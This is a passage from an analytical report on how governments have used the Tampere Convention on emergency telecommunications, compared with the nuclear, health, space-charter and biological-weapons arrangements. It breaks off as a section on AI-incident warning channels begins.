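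Article 13 makes the convention hard to amend. Two-thirds of all parties must approve a proposed amendment, so a government that does not reply in effect votes against it. The resulting protocol then takes effect only after 30 states consent to be bound by it.

When the annotated text came out in May 2007, the Convention had 35 parties. An amendment would have needed approval from 24 of them and ratification by 30, or six in every seven. With 50 parties today, it would need approval from 34 and ratification by 30. The ratification requirement has become easier to meet as membership has grown, but an amendment would still have to go through 30 national procedures, which took six and a half years for the original Convention.

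The main concern in the commentary was that a protocol could discourage states from joining the Convention. A protocol would be legally separate, and a new member could ignore it, but the commentary argued that governments might in practice see it as "an additional obstacle" to accession. A foreign ministry would have two documents to study and might reasonably wait to see whether the second succeeded. Members would also be divided between those bound by the old terms and those bound by the new. The commentary therefore advised against starting work on amendments without a parallel effort to promote the original treaty.

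Ireland's experience gives the fear some support, since talk of an amendment was enough to make it delay joining. But membership has stalled even without an amendment, with only four states joining since the end of 2012. The UN's record shows no amending protocol, so a government deciding today whether to join is still considering the 1998 text.

Leaving the Convention is much simpler than changing it, since Article 15 lets a party withdraw by written notice. No party has done so in more than twenty years. Members may be content with the treaty, but a state that has had to do almost nothing under it also has no reason to bother leaving.

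## What happened in real disasters

A formal request under the Convention should leave a record, because the requesting state either sends it to the operational coordinator or informs the coordinator of it. There is no known public record of such a request for any disaster since the treaty took effect in January 2005, and OCHA does not appear to publish a register of them. A government may still have made one, since OCHA's many situation reports or the coordinator's files could contain a case that nobody has written up.

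Informal use is harder to trace, because a relief worker who shows a customs officer a copy of the treaty has no reason to report it. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster offers to help governments meet their commitments under the Convention, so its staff have presumably cited the treaty to officials at some point. But no dated example that names a country and shipment has been found.

Counting is also difficult because some help between parties may have fallen under the Convention without anyone noticing. Article 4 does not require a government to mention the Convention when asking another party for help. If Oruva's president telephones her counterpart in Norland and asks for satellite terminals, one could argue that she has unknowingly made a request under the treaty and that Oruva must inform the coordinator. The request would be incomplete because it would not list the measures Oruva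 had taken on immunity and import, and it would not be a formal invocation unless the coordinator heard of it.

### What relief workers knew in 2002

In October and November 2002, a consultant to the Red Cross held workshops and interviews in South Asia, southern Africa and Central America. IFRC's *International Disaster Response Law Project* (2003) summarises his findings, which cover 13 countries. Participants knew of international efforts to ease the use of emergency telecommunications, including the Tampere Convention. Many still felt that bringing radios into a country and getting them on the air depended on personal relationships with officials, and often on long negotiations. In one country, local authorities let Red Cross delegates install radios in their vehicles but did not tell other departments, and the military arrested the delegates.

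Interviewees considered the influence of the Convention and similar agreements "negligible" because governments were not implementing them effectively. The treaty was still two years from taking effect, so interviewees were not judging its binding terms. The sample was also narrow, because the consultant spent about a week in each region and spoke mainly to Red Cross field workers with little legal training. But IFRC's *International Disaster Response Laws (IDRL) Project Report 2002-2003* (2003), which drew on research in more than 25 countries, similarly found that international instruments on disaster response were "largely unknown to government and field personnel".

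Some agreements did work. In one region, neighbouring countries had agreed on rules for importing one another's relief goods and had given their foreign ministries manuals on how to apply them. The IFRC reports that this made importing fast and efficient. The manuals probably helped a good deal, because officials can follow a written procedure without having read the treaty behind it.

The field studies also suggest why governments might rarely use a procedure that starts with a formal request. Three of the 13 governments made no formal request for international help, although some relief workers thought it necessary. One announced instead that it would accept "spontaneous gestures of solidarity", and extensive help followed. Another had already appealed three times in three years and did not want to do so again. Interviewees also mentioned national pride and the fear that foreigners would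 take over the response.

### The tsunami in Sri Lanka

The Indian Ocean tsunami reached Sri Lanka on 26 December 2004, 13 days before the Convention took effect, and killed more than 35,000 people there. The IFRC later wrote that the relief operation should have been the treaty's first "field test".

Some equipment arrived quickly. Télécoms Sans Frontières, a French organisation that provides communications in emergencies, says in *Sri Lanka* that its team deployed in less than 48 hours and supported aid agencies with satellite connections. Hewitt (2006) explains in detail why others had more trouble in *Legal issues from the international response to the tsunami in Sri Lanka*.

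An organisation that wanted to import a satellite station had to apply to the telecommunications regulator and state the station's frequencies and planned location. The regulator forwarded the application to the ministry responsible for public security. The defence ministry also had to approve the station. The organisation then had to apply to the regulator again for permission to use it.

One prominent international organisation struggled to import and license its radios despite its status agreement with the Sri Lankan government. Without the radios, its staff were potentially at risk in remote and volatile areas with little or no mobile coverage. The government replied that it considered the equipment military grade, and that many of the areas were affected by its long conflict with the Tamil Tigers.

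The officials had other reasons to be cautious about admitting every box marked as relief. Hewitt reports that some organisations deliberately labelled technical equipment as essential relief goods to avoid tax, and that the authorities said they had found grenades and heroin hidden among food supplies.

In May 2005, when the Convention had been in force for four months, the Sri Lankan government issued customs rules that still required communications equipment to have clearance from the regulator and the defence ministry. The rules did not mention the Convention. Hewitt found a lack of awareness of it in interviews in Sri Lanka, some as late as November 2005. Confusion after the disaster could explain why nobody thought of the treaty in the first weeks, but it explains the May rules less well. The qualifiers in Article 9 may have allowed such rules, but the government does not seem to have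 considered whether the article applied.

### Dominica after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Dominica, a party to the Convention, on 18 September 2017. It destroyed or severely damaged some 30 mobile sites and cut the fibre-optic backbone in several places. "We had a period in which we had no communications at all," the government's director of telecommunications told the World Food Programme. The government found that every telecommunication service except amateur radio was out from 19 to 21 September, according to *Dominica Post-Disaster Needs Assessment Cites Amateur Radio's Role after Maria* (2018), published by ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs.

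ITU supplied satellite terminals together with UltiSat, a company it had signed an agreement with that July. The World Food Programme, the government of Luxembourg and Ericsson Response, a volunteer programme of the Swedish equipment maker, sent staff and equipment. By 28 September, ten days after the hurricane, they had set up internet access at seven sites for more than 1,600 responders, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC SitRep 4* (2017). The operation also covered Sint Maarten, and by the time it ended in March 2018 it had connected over 2,900 users from local communities and 50 humanitarian organisations, according to the cluster's *Final ETC Situation Report #7* (2018).

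Luxembourg was also a party, so the Convention could have governed its help. Dominica could have asked Luxembourg for equipment under Article 4, informed the coordinator and given the technicians immunity under Article 5. No known account describes the operation in these terms, and it is unclear how the equipment cleared customs.

Customs may not have been much of an obstacle. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC SitRep 6* (January 2018) lists two challenges, poor coverage on the east coast and a lack of reliable electricity. Some of the equipment had been in the country for over three months by then, so a list of current problems was unlikely to include an old customs delay. But the agencies had seven sites running within ten days, so any delay was probably short.

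Dominica did relax its import rules for other goods. According to the Shelter Cluster's *Waiver for import duties for construction materials*, the government waived import duties of 5 to 30 per cent, and value-added tax of 15 per cent, on most building materials for six months. The waiver covered both commercial and non-commercial imports, so officials did not have to decide who counted as a relief organisation. It began on 19 October, a month after the hurricane. That was early enough for rebuilding houses, but a similar decree for radios would have come too late to help while the island had no communications.

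The mobile companies had to repair the public network, which meant reaching their damaged sites. *Mobile Industry Impact and Response in the Caribbean* (2018), by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, recommends agreeing priority access with the authorities in advance. It also reports that a huge amount of equipment was beyond repair. The Convention offers little to a local operator importing replacements, because a state need not extend the tax exemptions in Article 5 to companies based in its own territory.

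### Sri Lanka and Indonesia in 2025

Cyclone Ditwah hit Sri Lanka in late November 2025 and affected about 1.7 million people, according to IFRC's *Revised Emergency Appeal* (2026). India began a relief operation on 28 November. The Indian army restored communications in flooded areas over the OneWeb satellite network, in partnership with the Indian operator Airtel, according to NDTV's *In A First, Indian Army Deploys Satellite Internet*. The links let doctors in India advise on treating the injured and helped rescue teams coordinate, according to RNA Media's *India Leads A Tech-Driven Disaster Response In Sri Lanka* (2025).

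The Convention was designed for this kind of help, in which one party sends communications equipment and operators to another after a disaster. Yet no known report links India's deployment to the treaty. The two neighbours could arrange the help directly, and a message to the coordinator in New York probably would have added little for either of them.

In 2005, Sri Lanka's defence ministry had to approve every satellite station that an aid agency wanted to bring in. Twenty years later, the government let a foreign army set up satellite links. The Convention was in force for almost all of that time, but the end of the civil war in 2009 probably explains the change better.

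Sri Lanka, a party to the Convention, can be roughly compared with Indonesia, which has neither signed nor joined it and where floods devastated parts of Sumatra in the same weeks. Ada Derana's *Emergency relief measures offered to Sri Lankans* (2025) reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service, offered free access through December to new and existing customers in the affected regions of both countries. Starlink also said it was working with the Indonesian government to get terminals quickly to the worst-hit areas. Daily FT's *Starlink offers free connectivity in Sri Lanka after Cyclone Ditwah* (2025) reports that the company automatically credited customers' accounts in Sri Lanka, including suspended ones. Membership in the Convention made no visible difference to Starlink's offer, though it might have affected how fast new terminals cleared customs.

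Some of the help in Sri Lanka came from within the country. The Radio Society of Sri Lanka's *Cyclone Ditwah EmComm Operation* (2025) describes an emergency service run by local radio amateurs. It recommends a permanent partnership with the government's disaster management centre, radio stations in each district and a stronger network of repeaters. As in Dominica, equipment already in the country was useful partly because it did not have to clear customs.

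### Parties and non-parties compared

ITU's slides on its disaster work list deployments in both kinds of country. The table sets these beside the cases above.

| Disaster | Status under the Convention at the time | Communications help on record | Speed and customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, tsunami, 2004 | Ratified, but not yet in force | Télécoms Sans Frontières and other agencies | One team deployed within 48 hours; security approvals obstructed another organisation's radios |
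| Philippines, Typhoon Haiyan, 2013 | Neither signed nor joined | Satellite equipment and a mobile base station from ITU | Unclear |
| Nepal, earthquake, 2015 | Signatory only | Satellite equipment and training from ITU | Unclear |
| Haiti, Hurricane Matthew, 2016 | Signatory only | Satellite equipment from ITU | Unclear |
| Dominica, Hurricane Maria, 2017 | Party | ITU, UltiSat, the World Food Programme, Luxembourg and Ericsson Response | Seven sites running within ten days; customs treatment unclear |
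| Mozambique, Cyclone Idai, 2019 | Neither signed nor joined | ITU | Unclear |
| Indonesia, floods in Sumatra, 2025 | Neither signed nor joined | Starlink | Free service announced by 30 November; customs treatment unclear |
| Sri Lanka, Cyclone Ditwah, 2025 | Party | Indian Army and Starlink | Indian relief operation began on 28 November; customs treatment unclear |

A state evidently does not have to be a party to the convention to get help. The table cannot show whether parties get help faster, because ITU gives no arrival times for individual disasters and does not describe how the equipment cleared customs. A list of completed deployments also leaves out any equipment that never arrived. Both Nepal and Mozambique had obstructed relief radios or satellite phones in the years before IFRC's 2007 study, and it would be useful to know whether ITU's terminals were subject to the same rules.

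Tonga and Morocco, both parties to the Convention, have had large disasters more recently. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's undersea cable to the rest of the world, and ash on the airport's runway kept relief aircraft from landing for several days. A customs waiver would not have helped until the runway was cleared. After the earthquake of September 2023, Morocco accepted search teams from Spain, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and did not take up many other offers. Spain and the United Kingdom are also parties. Article 4 lets a state choose among offers, but any government can do so without a treaty. There appears to be no published account connecting the Convention with either disaster.

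### The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster

The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, which the World Food Programme leads worldwide, now does much of the coordination that the drafters expected from the operational coordinator. It is one of 11 clusters designated by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee and carried out more than 40 operations between 2005 and July 2022, according to a presentation by ITU and the Cluster.

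To activate a cluster formally, the senior UN humanitarian official in the country consults the aid agencies there and sends a proposal to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who seeks the agreement of the Standing Committee's heads. The Emergency Relief Coordinator is also the Convention's operational coordinator, but this procedure does not involve the treaty. It lets an aid agency raise the need for communications itself, whereas under Article 4 only a government can make the request.

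The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster does not always follow its own formal procedure either. Its *Dominica* reports that nobody activated the Cluster there after Hurricane Maria. Instead, the World Food Programme supported a response coordinated by the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency. The Cluster's partners still sent equipment, and the Cluster still published situation reports and appealed for money. Relief agencies seem to treat formal triggers as optional when they already know one another and the government wants them there, which may partly explain why nobody invokes the Convention.

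Donors and partners pay for the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's operations. The Cluster's *ETC factsheet Hurricane Irma* (2017) reports that it had received $0.5 million of the $1.9 million it sought for the Caribbean that year. Companies and governments also lend people and equipment. The affected government does not receive a bill, so it does not need the payment agreement that Article 7 describes. But the Cluster's appeals for money may fall short, and it has no authority over customs or radio frequencies, so it must ask each government for permission, much as relief teams did before 1998.

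### Equipment from ITU and the satellite companies

ITU's deployments are simpler, because the government usually asks for the equipment itself. ITU pays for shipping the terminals both ways and for calls and data, and it trains people to use the equipment. After floods and mudslides in Dominica in 2015, it sent satellite phones, broadband terminals, solar chargers and laptops. ITU said these supported relief and coordination. It sent equipment to the island again in 2017.

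A government has an interest in releasing equipment it requested for its own disaster office, so ITU's shipments probably clear customs more easily than a foreign charity's. This also limits what we can learn from them about the border problem. According to ITU's slides, its staff are also tasked with working with the Cluster to get partners' equipment through customs and helping with licences. The slides describe the Convention as critical to this work, provided that countries implement it nationally.

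After a disaster, many organisations want the same satellite links at once, and capacity runs short. Under the Crisis Connectivity Charter, which dates from 2015, satellite operators undertake to make equipment and capacity available to humanitarian agencies through the Cluster. The Charter does not bind the affected state, so an operator could reserve capacity over Oruva for an aid agency that Oruva's regulator then forbids to transmit.

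Commercial satellite internet has reduced the need for specialised equipment. Where a company already has customers, as Starlink did in Sri Lanka, people with terminals can keep using them after a disaster if they have power. New terminals still have to enter the country, and a company without an operating licence there has to deal with the regulator like everyone else. The company also sets the terms of any free service. Starlink offered it until the end of December, while IFRC planned its own work in Sri Lanka until the end of 2027.

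### Immunities and hand luggage

UN agencies can rely on the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities whether or not the affected state has joined the Tampere Convention. IFRC explains that the 1946 convention gives them access to means of communication and special rights to import the equipment they need. IFRC has similar rights where it has signed a status agreement with the government. But it notes that exemption from duty and certain inspections does not necessarily speed up processing. Officials may also refuse to apply an exemption when they consider the equipment a security risk, as happened in Sri Lanka.

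Charities and companies usually have no such agreement, and Article 5 offers them immunity only if there is a request under the treaty. No request has been documented, so there is no documented case of a charity's technician receiving this immunity. A charity could get the same protection from national law or a separate agreement, but the Convention was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Some organisations avoid the import procedure. According to CARE guidance, where customs duties are very high, staff often find it easier to carry equipment into the country by hand "for personal use" than to import it formally. This is practical, especially with small modern terminals, but a staff member carrying several satellite phones would have difficulty convincing an inspector that they are all for her own use. Equipment carried this way does not appear in records of customs delays, and nobody needs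 to cite a treaty to bring it in.

### Why the record is so thin

Poor record-keeping could hide almost all informal use, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of recorded formal invocations. A request circulated by the coordinator would reach ministries in many countries, and ITU and OCHA, which have promoted the treaty for years, would have had good reason to publicise a success. A direct request reported only to the coordinator could more easily have gone unnoticed. Governments have therefore probably made few or no formal requests through the coordinator, while the number of informal uses is unknown.

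Sri Lanka, a party to the Convention, wrote customs rules for relief radios after the Convention took effect and ignored it. That case and the list of obstacles that ITU and the Cluster presented in 2022 support criticism of the treaty, but both concern Article 9 and the lack of national rules to carry it out. They do not show that the whole treaty has failed, because the request procedure in Article 4 has hardly been tried. Nobody can say whether the coordinator would circulate a request quickly or whether other parties would answer.

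That procedure seems outdated rather than defective. A government that needs terminals can ask ITU, a neighbour or the Cluster, which are probably offices it already knows. In 1998 the drafters could reasonably expect states to hold much of the useful equipment. In the cases since 2013, companies, UN agencies and ITU provided a large part of it, and Article 4 does not oblige any of them to reply to a request. Even when Luxembourg and India sent help to fellow parties, they apparently did so without using the messages the treaty provides for.

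The barriers at the border remain, however. The Cluster, ITU and the satellite companies can bring more equipment to a country than relief teams could in 1998, but none of them can make the country's officials let it in. Aid agencies were still reporting limited success with telecommunications imports in several crises in 2026. The bodies that do this work still see a use for the treaty. ITU, the Cluster, the UN refugee agency and GSMA drew up six actions on connectivity in emergencies and devoted one to the Convention, according to the presentation by ITU and the Cluster. They may value it as an argument to use with governments, even if they do not expect anyone to send a request under Article 4.

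A more favourable possibility is that the Convention works through national law, where outsiders do not see it. If Oruva had passed a good implementing law, its customs officer would cite that law when releasing a terminal, and might never have heard of Tampere. Similarly, some interviewees in the Red Cross field studies could give very few examples of using their status agreements to solve a problem, and IFRC attributed this partly to the agreements having prevented problems from arising.

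Sweden's amendment of its immunity law shows that membership can lead to legal change. Dominica may have restored internet access quickly because it had workable rules, but an equally good explanation is that the small island's government urgently wanted the equipment and its main helpers included a UN agency with its own immunities. To detect a hidden benefit of the treaty, researchers would need to compare how long customs held relief radios in parties with an implementing law, in parties without one, and in comparable states outside the treaty. Nobody appears to have published such figures. Publishing a version of the coordinator's Article 9 list would be the natural first step.

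## How other emergency treaties and arrangements compare

Governments have hardly used the Tampere Convention's request procedure. They may dislike putting emergency help into treaties at all, or this treaty may offer them too little. Comparing it with similar arrangements in other fields, some of which are used far more, can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. On 26 September, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear safety, adopted two treaties, one on warning other states of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a state that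 has had one.

The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986. It needed the consent of only three states, and three gave it on the day of adoption, according to the text published as the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention followed in February 1987. Chernobyl gave governments a strong motive, and they could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Tampere drafters also had experts' proposals, but no single disaster forced governments to act on them, and the drafters required the consent of 30 states.

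The notification duty applies to accidents that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state responsible for the reactor or other facility must notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith", with no deadline set in hours. It must report what happened, when and exactly where, and then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release and the weather. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the duty, though states may report them voluntarily.

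The assistance convention is the treaty most similar to the Tampere Convention. A state in need may ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA. It must specify the "scope and type" of help it wants, and a party that receives the request must "promptly" decide and reply. Neither treaty obliges any party to help. Further articles cover payment, immunity, the return of equipment and the end of assistance. The wording of the two treaties is so similar that the Tampere drafters probably worked from the assistance convention.

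The two treaties differ on immunity. Under the nuclear treaty, a party must protect foreign teams unless it declared on joining that it would not. A helper can look up those declarations before sending anyone. Under Article 5 of the Tampere Convention, the helper would have to study the receiving state's law.

### The agency behind the nuclear treaties

The IAEA already had staff and a budget when governments gave it these tasks. Its Incident and Emergency Centre works day and night with 29 permanent experts, and more than 200 other staff are on standby for a major emergency, according to an IAEA article reposted by Energy Jobline, *From Preparedness to Resilience*. When a state officially asks for help, the centre assesses the request, gives initial advice and may then send a fact-finding mission, as the IAEA's *International assistance* explains. The requesting government therefore gets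 advice from the agency before any other state has replied.

The agency also runs a register of national capabilities called RANET, set up in 2000. States list experts, equipment and materials they could send abroad, and can revise their entries at any time. The IAEA tells prospective members that registration does not automatically oblige them to help. When the United Arab Emirates joined, it registered skills such as radiation surveys and medical support. The providers would include two hospitals and the company that runs the country's nuclear plant, according to Gulf Today (2024).

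That is roughly the inventory that the Tampere coordinator never completed. The nuclear version exists but is incomplete. It opened 14 years after the assistance convention was adopted, and by March 2024 only 43 countries had registered anything. Governments seem reluctant to list what they own even when a well-staffed agency asks. The nuclear list is probably also easier to maintain, because few institutions in any country can treat radiation injuries, whereas satellite phones are stored in offices throughout a government.

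The officials responsible for the two treaties in each country meet regularly and held their eleventh meeting in Vienna in June 2022. The IAEA reports to its member states on work under the treaties and is still recruiting parties (IAEA, 2025). The Tampere Convention's parties hold no such meetings.

The notification convention has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four of them are international organisations, including Euratom, the European atomic energy community. By letting such organisations join, the 1986 convention avoided a problem that later delayed several European accessions to the Tampere Convention, which only states can join. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the notification convention in 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Convention on Early Notification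 of a Nuclear Accident*. Uzbekistan rejected binding dispute settlement, much as Saudi Arabia did when it joined the Tampere Convention that year.

### When governments used the nuclear treaties, and when they did not

In September 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated with radioactive caesium. Brazil asked the IAEA for help under the assistance convention, which had been in force for seven months. Foreign doctors and radiation specialists came to advise.

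A more recent example is Ukraine, whose nuclear plants have been at risk since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. IAEA head Rafael Grossi linked the agency's help to Ukraine with the two conventions when he spoke to the Vienna meeting that June, according to an IAEA article reposted by FluTrackers (2022). His remarks do not show how much the treaties contributed, since the agency might have sent people anyway. Still, nobody seems to have said anything similar about the Tampere Convention after a disaster.

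The notification duty has worked less well in at least one case. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur in nature. French investigators traced it to the region between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant in the southern Urals was the source, and no government reported an accident. The concentrations over Europe were low, so even a release from that plant might not have met the treaty's threshold. Other countries still had to learn of the release from their own instruments, as Sweden had in 1986.

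### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations are the main treaty rules on the cross-border spread of disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the present version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and it took effect in 2007. When amendments came into force in September 2025, the Regulations had 196 parties.

The International Health Regulations owe their wide membership largely to an unusual rule in WHO's constitution. Health regulations bind every WHO member that does not reject them by a set date, whereas the Tampere Convention binds only states that act to join it. Since many states seem to have neglected the convention more than they opposed it, a similar rule might have brought a good number of them in. But few organisations have the power to bind their members this way, and governments would be unlikely to grant it for emergency telecommunications.

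Each state must name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When the government receives a report of an urgent health event, it has 48 hours to assess it. For most diseases, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

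If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notification whatever the answers. WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It then asks the government to verify them, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.

This last power partly makes up for a weakness of any notification duty, since the state with the information may prefer to withhold it. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, from a notice on the city health commission's website and a disease-alert service. It asked the Chinese authorities for verification the next day and received information from them on 3 January. The reply took longer than the Regulations allowed, and WHO had no power under them to inspect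 for itself.

WHO itself was also slow to act. Its director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after a committee of experts met and failed to agree. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by that first meeting, on 22 January. The panel considered the Regulations too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval.

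A second problem is that a country can suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The Regulations require states to justify such measures to WHO, but they do not let WHO lift them. A health minister who watched this could reasonably conclude that it is better to keep assessing for another week before reporting.

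The amendments adopted in 2024 and in force since 19 September 2025 address some of this. They add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations domestically. They also set up a committee of the parties to promote implementation. The 24-hour rule is unchanged, and the amendments provide no penalty for breaking it. The United States was among the states that rejected them.

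Governments have sometimes met the 24-hour deadline and sometimes missed it, but everyone can see when a reply is late. The Tampere Convention requires states to reply "promptly", so nobody can say with confidence when a reply is overdue.

### Satellite images after disasters

Space agencies set up the most heavily used of these channels without a treaty. After a UN conference on outer space in July 1999, the European and French agencies launched the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, and the Canadian agency joined in October 2000. The members, now 17 agencies and satellite operators, agree to supply free images of disaster areas on a best-effort basis.

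Only an "authorised user", usually a national disaster agency, can activate the International Charter Space and Major Disasters. The user reports a disaster to a single contact point open day and night. Members then direct their satellites at the area, and the charter's secretariat appoints a volunteer project manager. The manager has specialists turn the images into maps of damage such as flooded streets or collapsed buildings. The user receives the maps "within a matter of hours or days", according to the charter's *What is the Charter?*.

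At first, only users in member countries could activate the charter directly. Its members have since let disaster authorities in any country apply, and the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) reports that there were 98 authorised users from 87 countries in early 2025. A country without a user can still benefit, because a user may request activation on behalf of a country it cooperates with. According to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *1,000 activations for the International Charter*, 55 per cent of all activations have come from a foreign user, a UN body or an Asian regional network.

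UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, triggered the thousandth activation of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters on 3 November 2025, after an earthquake near Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan. The images showed little damage, which also helped rescuers see where they were not needed. In June 2026, the UN training institute that runs UNOSAT requested activation on behalf of another UN office the day after a severe earthquake in Venezuela (International Charter Space and Major Disasters, *Earthquake in Venezuela*, 2026). Venezuela is a party to the Tampere Convention, but no UN body could have made the request in its place under that treaty.

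Use of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters grew slowly, from 11 activations in 2001 to 63 in 2023 (Wannop, *The International Charter*, 2024). The charter's *24th Annual Report of the Charter* lists a record 85 activations in 52 countries for 2024. The latest known activation, number 1,041, came on 11 July 2026 for heavy rain from a typhoon, according to the charter's *Typhoon Bavi in the Philippines* (2026).

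Many of these calls concerned disasters in which relief teams also needed radios. The International Astronautical Federation, which gave the charter its 2026 award, counts more than 1,035 activations, including those for the 2004 tsunami, Typhoon Haiyan, the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, Hurricane Maria and the 2019 floods in Mozambique (IAF, 2026). These are five of the eight disasters compared in the previous section. In each, someone saw the need for outside help and asked for it. Nobody is known to have made a request under the Tampere Convention, although membership would have allowed only some of these countries to do so.

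The charter has an easier job, though, because the affected government does not have to clear equipment through customs, admit foreign staff or license transmitters. Its members have also kept its scope narrow. Wannop notes that users cannot activate it for war or for slow disasters such as drought. It does not replace a communications treaty, since someone on the ground has to receive the maps, often over networks that the disaster has damaged.

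### An assistance clause that nobody has used

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons and has nearly 190 parties. Under Article VII, each party agrees to help any other party that asks, "if the Security Council decides" that a violation of the treaty has exposed that party to danger.

When the parties reviewed the treaty in 2006, they noted "with satisfaction" that nobody had ever invoked this article. That still appears to be true. *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*, an undated page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states that no party has invoked it since 1975, and there is no sign of a later case. In October 2022, Russia complained to the Security Council about laboratories in Ukraine, but it used Article VI, which deals with suspected violations. According to UNODA,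 the Council did not adopt Russia's proposed resolution.

The parties' satisfaction makes sense, because a request under Article VII would mean that somebody had probably used a biological weapon. UNODA also describes the clause as a deterrent, since an attacker gains less if the victim can count on help from everyone else. If the clause does deter attacks, it would never be used, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether it has deterred any.

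Rarity is only part of the explanation. The Security Council must first decide that a violation has put the state in danger, and any of its five permanent members can veto that decision. A state with an epidemic of unknown origin would have to persuade the Council before it could count on help under the treaty, and it could get doctors sooner by asking WHO. No state invoked Article VII after the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia, a charge that many scientists came to doubt.

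Zanders (2018) writes in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* that the parties "hardly looked at" the clause for decades, and counts it among the treaty's more obscure provisions. The parties have since discussed guidelines for requests, a database of available help and mobile medical units. In October 2025, assistance was still one of seven subjects on which governments were negotiating measures, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

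The parties to the Tampere Convention have had repeated disasters, so the rarity of emergencies cannot explain why governments have not used its procedure. Deterrence cannot explain it either, because a treaty does not deter natural hazards such as cyclones.

### Side by side

| Arrangement | Duty to notify | Deadline | Permanent desk | Membership | Recorded use | Benefit to the state that calls |
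|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere Convention | None | "Promptly" for replies to requests | OCHA's general duty desk | 50 parties | No known formal invocation | A reply from other parties, and agreed terms for helpers |
| Nuclear notification convention | Yes, if a release may cross a border | "Forthwith" | IAEA emergency centre | 136 parties | Cited for the IAEA's work in Ukraine | Small, since the warning mostly helps neighbours |
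| Nuclear assistance convention | None | "Promptly" for replies to requests | IAEA emergency centre | More than 120 parties | Brazil in 1987; cited for Ukraine | Advice from the IAEA, and specialists from other states |
| International Health Regulations | Yes | 24 hours after assessment | WHO and national focal points | 196 parties in September 2025 | Eight international emergencies declared from 2009 to 2024 | Help from WHO, at the risk of travel and trade restrictions |
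| Space charter | None | None | Contact point open day and night | 17 members; users in 87 countries | 1,041 activations by 11 July 2026 | Free maps |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | None | None | None | Nearly 190 parties | None | Help from all parties, if the Security Council agrees |

The treaty form does not seem to deter governments from using the Tampere procedure. The nuclear assistance convention is also a treaty, with nearly the same request clause, the same vague "promptly" and the same freedom to refuse, yet Brazil turned to it within months. The space charter shows that a channel can work without a treaty, but it gives no reason to think that its users would stop calling on it if it became one.

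A large membership does not ensure use either, as the biological weapons clause shows. A duty to notify does not explain use, because the space charter and the nuclear assistance convention are used without one. Every channel in the table with a record of use has a desk staffed at night, but so does OCHA, so night staffing alone does not lead to use.

The resources a coordinating office can draw on seem to matter more than the office itself. The IAEA can send its own experts, and the charter's members have agreed in advance to point more than 270 satellites where a user asks, whereas the Tampere coordinator can only forward requests.

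The other sources of help open to a government probably matter as much. A government that has found a broken caesium source in a scrapyard has few places to ask, the IAEA being the obvious one, while a government that needs satellite terminals has several. In 2007 the IFRC already saw a potential overlap among the various systems for passing on requests and offers of disaster aid. The Tampere procedure has to compete with those systems and is not necessarily better because it is in a treaty.

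This comparison covers only six arrangements, which differ in almost every respect, so nobody can isolate the effect of one feature. They are also among the best known of their kind, and obscure failures would be easy to miss. The entries for recorded use count different things. An activation of the space charter is free for the caller and happens more than once a week in a busy year, while a nuclear emergency serious enough for foreign help is rare. Publicity may also distort the comparison, because the charter's members announce every activation and OCHA publishes no register of requests. The comparison is enough to show that governments will use an emergency treaty, but it is much weaker evidence of why they do not use the Tampere Convention.

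A practical trial would be more informative than adding a seventh row to the table. ITU could let the Tampere coordinator release satellite terminals from ITU's regional stores as soon as a party's request arrived. The procedure would then provide immediate help for the first time, and ITU could soon see from parties' response whether they had stayed away because the coordinator had nothing to give.

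## What the record suggests for AI incidents

In 2026 governments began arranging ways to warn one another about AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to causing it. The Tampere Convention does not mention AI systems, but it could apply to some of the emergencies they cause. Its history also offers limited evidence about what an emergency channel for AI would need.

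### If an AI system brought down a network

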